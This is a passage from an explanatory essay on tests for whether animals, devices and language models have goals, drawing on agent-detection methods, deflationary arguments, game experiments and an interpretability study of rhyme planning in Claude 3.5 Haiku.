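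The weights given to the hypotheses before we see any behaviour include a simplicity assumption. Each of the four possible goals got a weight of 1/4. If there were 1,000 possible goals, *G* would fall to 1/7,000, and the same six steps would leave only a 10% probability that the triangle is an agent. In the most general version of the method, a hypothesis that takes ℓ bits to describe gets a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight.

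Orseau and colleagues say that the effect of these weights soon fades as evidence comes in, which is true if the hypotheses make different predictions. If the agent and device hypotheses always predict the same behaviour, our choice between them depends on the weights however long we watch. Morgan's canon would then favour the device, whereas this method favours whichever has the shorter description. For example, AlphaGo's policy network, part of a program that plays the board game Go, simply responds to the position on the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of the network's numerical settings.

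The agent's description is short partly because it leaves out the work of finding the best move. Orseau and colleagues noticed that almost everything might look like an agent if they penalised devices for computing time but didn't penalise agents for planning. They suggest squaring the weight of each goal to compensate, which would reduce the weight of a 10-bit goal from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in a million. Some such penalty is reasonable, but we can't determine its size from the triangle's behaviour.

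### Changing what an action does

A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly without trying to. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that Orseau and colleagues' method might count the rock as an agent, because the method is based only on what a system actually does. They propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way. The rock isn't an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

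They illustrate this with a mouse on ice that can head left or right for some cheese. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse ends up on the side it headed for 75% of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). We can change where the cheese usually is, or which way the mouse usually slips.

| Cheese is usually on the | Mouse usually ends up | Success heading left | Success heading right |
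|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Where it headed | 30% | 70% |
| Left | Where it headed | 70% | 30% |
| Right | On the opposite side | 70% | 30% |
| Left | On the opposite side | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that is trying to get the cheese should change direction whenever the better choice changes, provided it knows about the change. A mouse that always heads right would do well in the first and last cases, but only by luck.

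Psychologists already run experiments like this, which change whether an action brings about an outcome, not how much the outcome is worth, as outcome devaluation does. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, people first pressed a key that made a reward more likely. The experimenters then made pressing reduce the chance of a reward. People who had trained for three days cut down on pressing just as much as people with less training.

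Kenton and colleagues' criterion is easier to meet than outcome devaluation, though, because they let the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials. An animal that learned only by chained association would eventually change direction too, so it would count as an agent under their criterion. But it would still press a lever for spoiled food, and so would fail the devaluation test. Anyone who says that a system "has goals" should therefore say which test it passed.

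Whether a system meets the criterion also depends on where we draw its boundary. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, a thermostat would go on switching it on in the cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same about many programs that learn by trial and error, because the training process adapts but the finished program usually doesn't. A jewel beetle that goes on courting beer bottles might be a similar case, if natural selection could adapt to the bottles over generations but the beetle couldn't.

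### "It merely predicts the next word"

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. They then usually train it further to follow instructions and give good answers. A common deflationary argument is that such a program merely predicts the next word, so it can't have goals, beliefs or understanding.

Saying that a language model predicts the next word describes its task, not how it performs that task. Someone predicting a grandmaster's next move might remember similar games or work out which move wins, and only the second method involves thinking about how to win. So the fact that a model predicts words counts against the claim that it has goals only if we also know that its way of predicting involves no goals. Later training also rewards most models for whole answers, not just for matching the next word of a text.

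The deflationist has better arguments. In their 2025 paper *Deflating Deflationism*, Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street examine two of them. One is that language models' impressive behaviour isn't robust. Models have passed written tests of mindreading, for instance, and then failed when researchers made simple changes to the questions. A system that understood the original questions should have been able to answer the changed ones.

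The other argument is that we can explain why a model sounds as if it had a mind without supposing that it has one. A model learns from text by people who wanted things, so it might well write "I want to help you" whether or not it wants anything itself. Its words are then very weak evidence that it does. Capraro (2026) likewise says in *LLMorphism* that similar language doesn't show similar cognition. People use language as creatures with bodies, needs and responsibilities, while a language model learns statistical regularities in text.

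People also readily assume that fluent words have a mind behind them. In the 1960s, users credited the chatbot ELIZA with understanding, although it relied on simple pattern-matching. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out that better performance could simply strengthen this illusion.

These arguments are good reasons to distrust conversation as evidence of a mind, but they don't show that language models have no mental states. Grzankowski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They think we can sometimes credit models with beliefs and desires, if we understand these in an undemanding way, but should be more cautious about consciousness. A deflationist may reply that if so little is needed to count as a desire, we learn little from hearing that a model has one. That is a fair objection, and a good reason to say exactly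 what we expect the model to do if it has the desire.

Comparisons with people can also be unfair to the models. Buckner thinks psychologists measure animals against an idealised human, and he has made a similar complaint about comparisons between people and neural networks. In a 2024 paper on anthropocentric bias, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf distinguish two mistakes. We may blame a model's failure on a lack of ability when something else caused it, or dismiss a model's successful method because people use a different one.

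The first mistake would have been easy to make in a recent experiment on mindreading. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored an average of 18.5 points, far below the human players. When the researchers asked it to predict the employer's choice first, it averaged 27.8, not significantly different from the human score.

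But the deflationist can also find support in this experiment. The extra step raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions of what the employer would do were worse than chance. The improvement therefore didn't come from predicting the employer accurately.

Sohail and colleagues therefore also compared explanations of the players' choices. In the simplest, a player learns which choice brings the highest reward without representing the opponent at all. In the richest, which fitted the human players best, a player anticipates how their own choices will affect the opponent's. Sohail and colleagues also report signs of this kind of reasoning in language models, though these varied greatly with the model's maker and size. This is better evidence than a conversation because the simple explanation could have fitted best. But it still comes only from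 the models' choices, and a system might reason about an opponent without having any goals of its own.

### Looking inside a model

Researchers can examine the workings of a language model in far more detail than those of a chimpanzee. In 2025 a team at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which includes a study of whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. The model might write a line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it might choose the rhyme first and write the line to lead up to it.

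The model received the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Before it wrote any of that line, its internal activity already represented the word "rabbit". This alone would be weak evidence of planning, because the activity might not have affected the line.

The team therefore changed the model's activity directly. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", though that word didn't rhyme. They tried similar changes with other poems, and the model usually ended the line with the word they had added. They had expected that it didn't plan ahead.

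This is strong evidence that the model had a possible ending in mind, in the sense that an internal state represented the ending and influenced the words leading up to it. It is also evidence that a program that produces one word at a time can look further ahead, because choosing the ending first helps the model choose the words before it.

The deflationist can reply that planning one line of verse is a modest achievement, and that a model trained on a great deal of poetry would be expected to learn to do it. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the model wasn't planning. A stronger reply is that a model can plan a word without wanting it. The experiment showed that changing the planned word changes the words leading up to it, but not that the model values one planned word more than another.

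A test closer to outcome devaluation would change the value of the ending. The experimenters could tell the model that the reader hates rabbits, then check whether the planned word changes and whether the whole line changes with it. To apply Kenton and colleagues' criterion, they could give a model unfamiliar buttons, tell it that two of them have swapped functions, and see whether it adapts. The buttons should be unfamiliar so that the model can't rely on text about people in the same situation. The model's connections don't change while it is in use, but it may still adapt to what it has just read.

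Even if it passed, we would have to ask where the goal came from. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy, though people set its objectives and limits. A model that adapts skilfully to book someone a cheap flight is pursuing a goal, but it may have no goal involving flights once the instruction is removed.

### Goals, understanding and feelings

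*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) takes Kenton and colleagues' definition to describe functional agency, which concerns what a system does, not whether it has any experience. Outcome devaluation and the study of rhymes don't test for experience either. A system that passes tests like these may still lack understanding, feelings or any claim to moral concern.

Tony could have had a goal without understanding latches, and a system might also understand something without having goals. For example, a program that could explain why bridges stand up might only ever answer questions about bridges.

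Freire and colleagues note that people judge minds along two dimensions: agency, which includes planning and self-control, and experience, which includes pain and pleasure. Crediting a system with agency doesn't commit us to thinking that it is sentient or that its welfare matters. A chess program pursues checkmate, but few people worry about its welfare when it loses. Conversely, a newborn baby can be in pain before it can do much to pursue a goal.

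If moral status depends on sentience, failing a test of goal-directed action is no reason to disregard an animal's pain, and passing one doesn't show that a machine can suffer. Evidence about pain in rats, for example, comes from such things as their nervous systems and their responses to painkillers, and it would be just as good if every rat pressed levers purely out of habit. Someone who thinks that having aims of one's own also matters morally will give tests of goal-directed action more weight, but will still need to know whether the aims are the system's own. On either view, how probable moral status must be to justify protection depends on how bad it would be to get the answer wrong.
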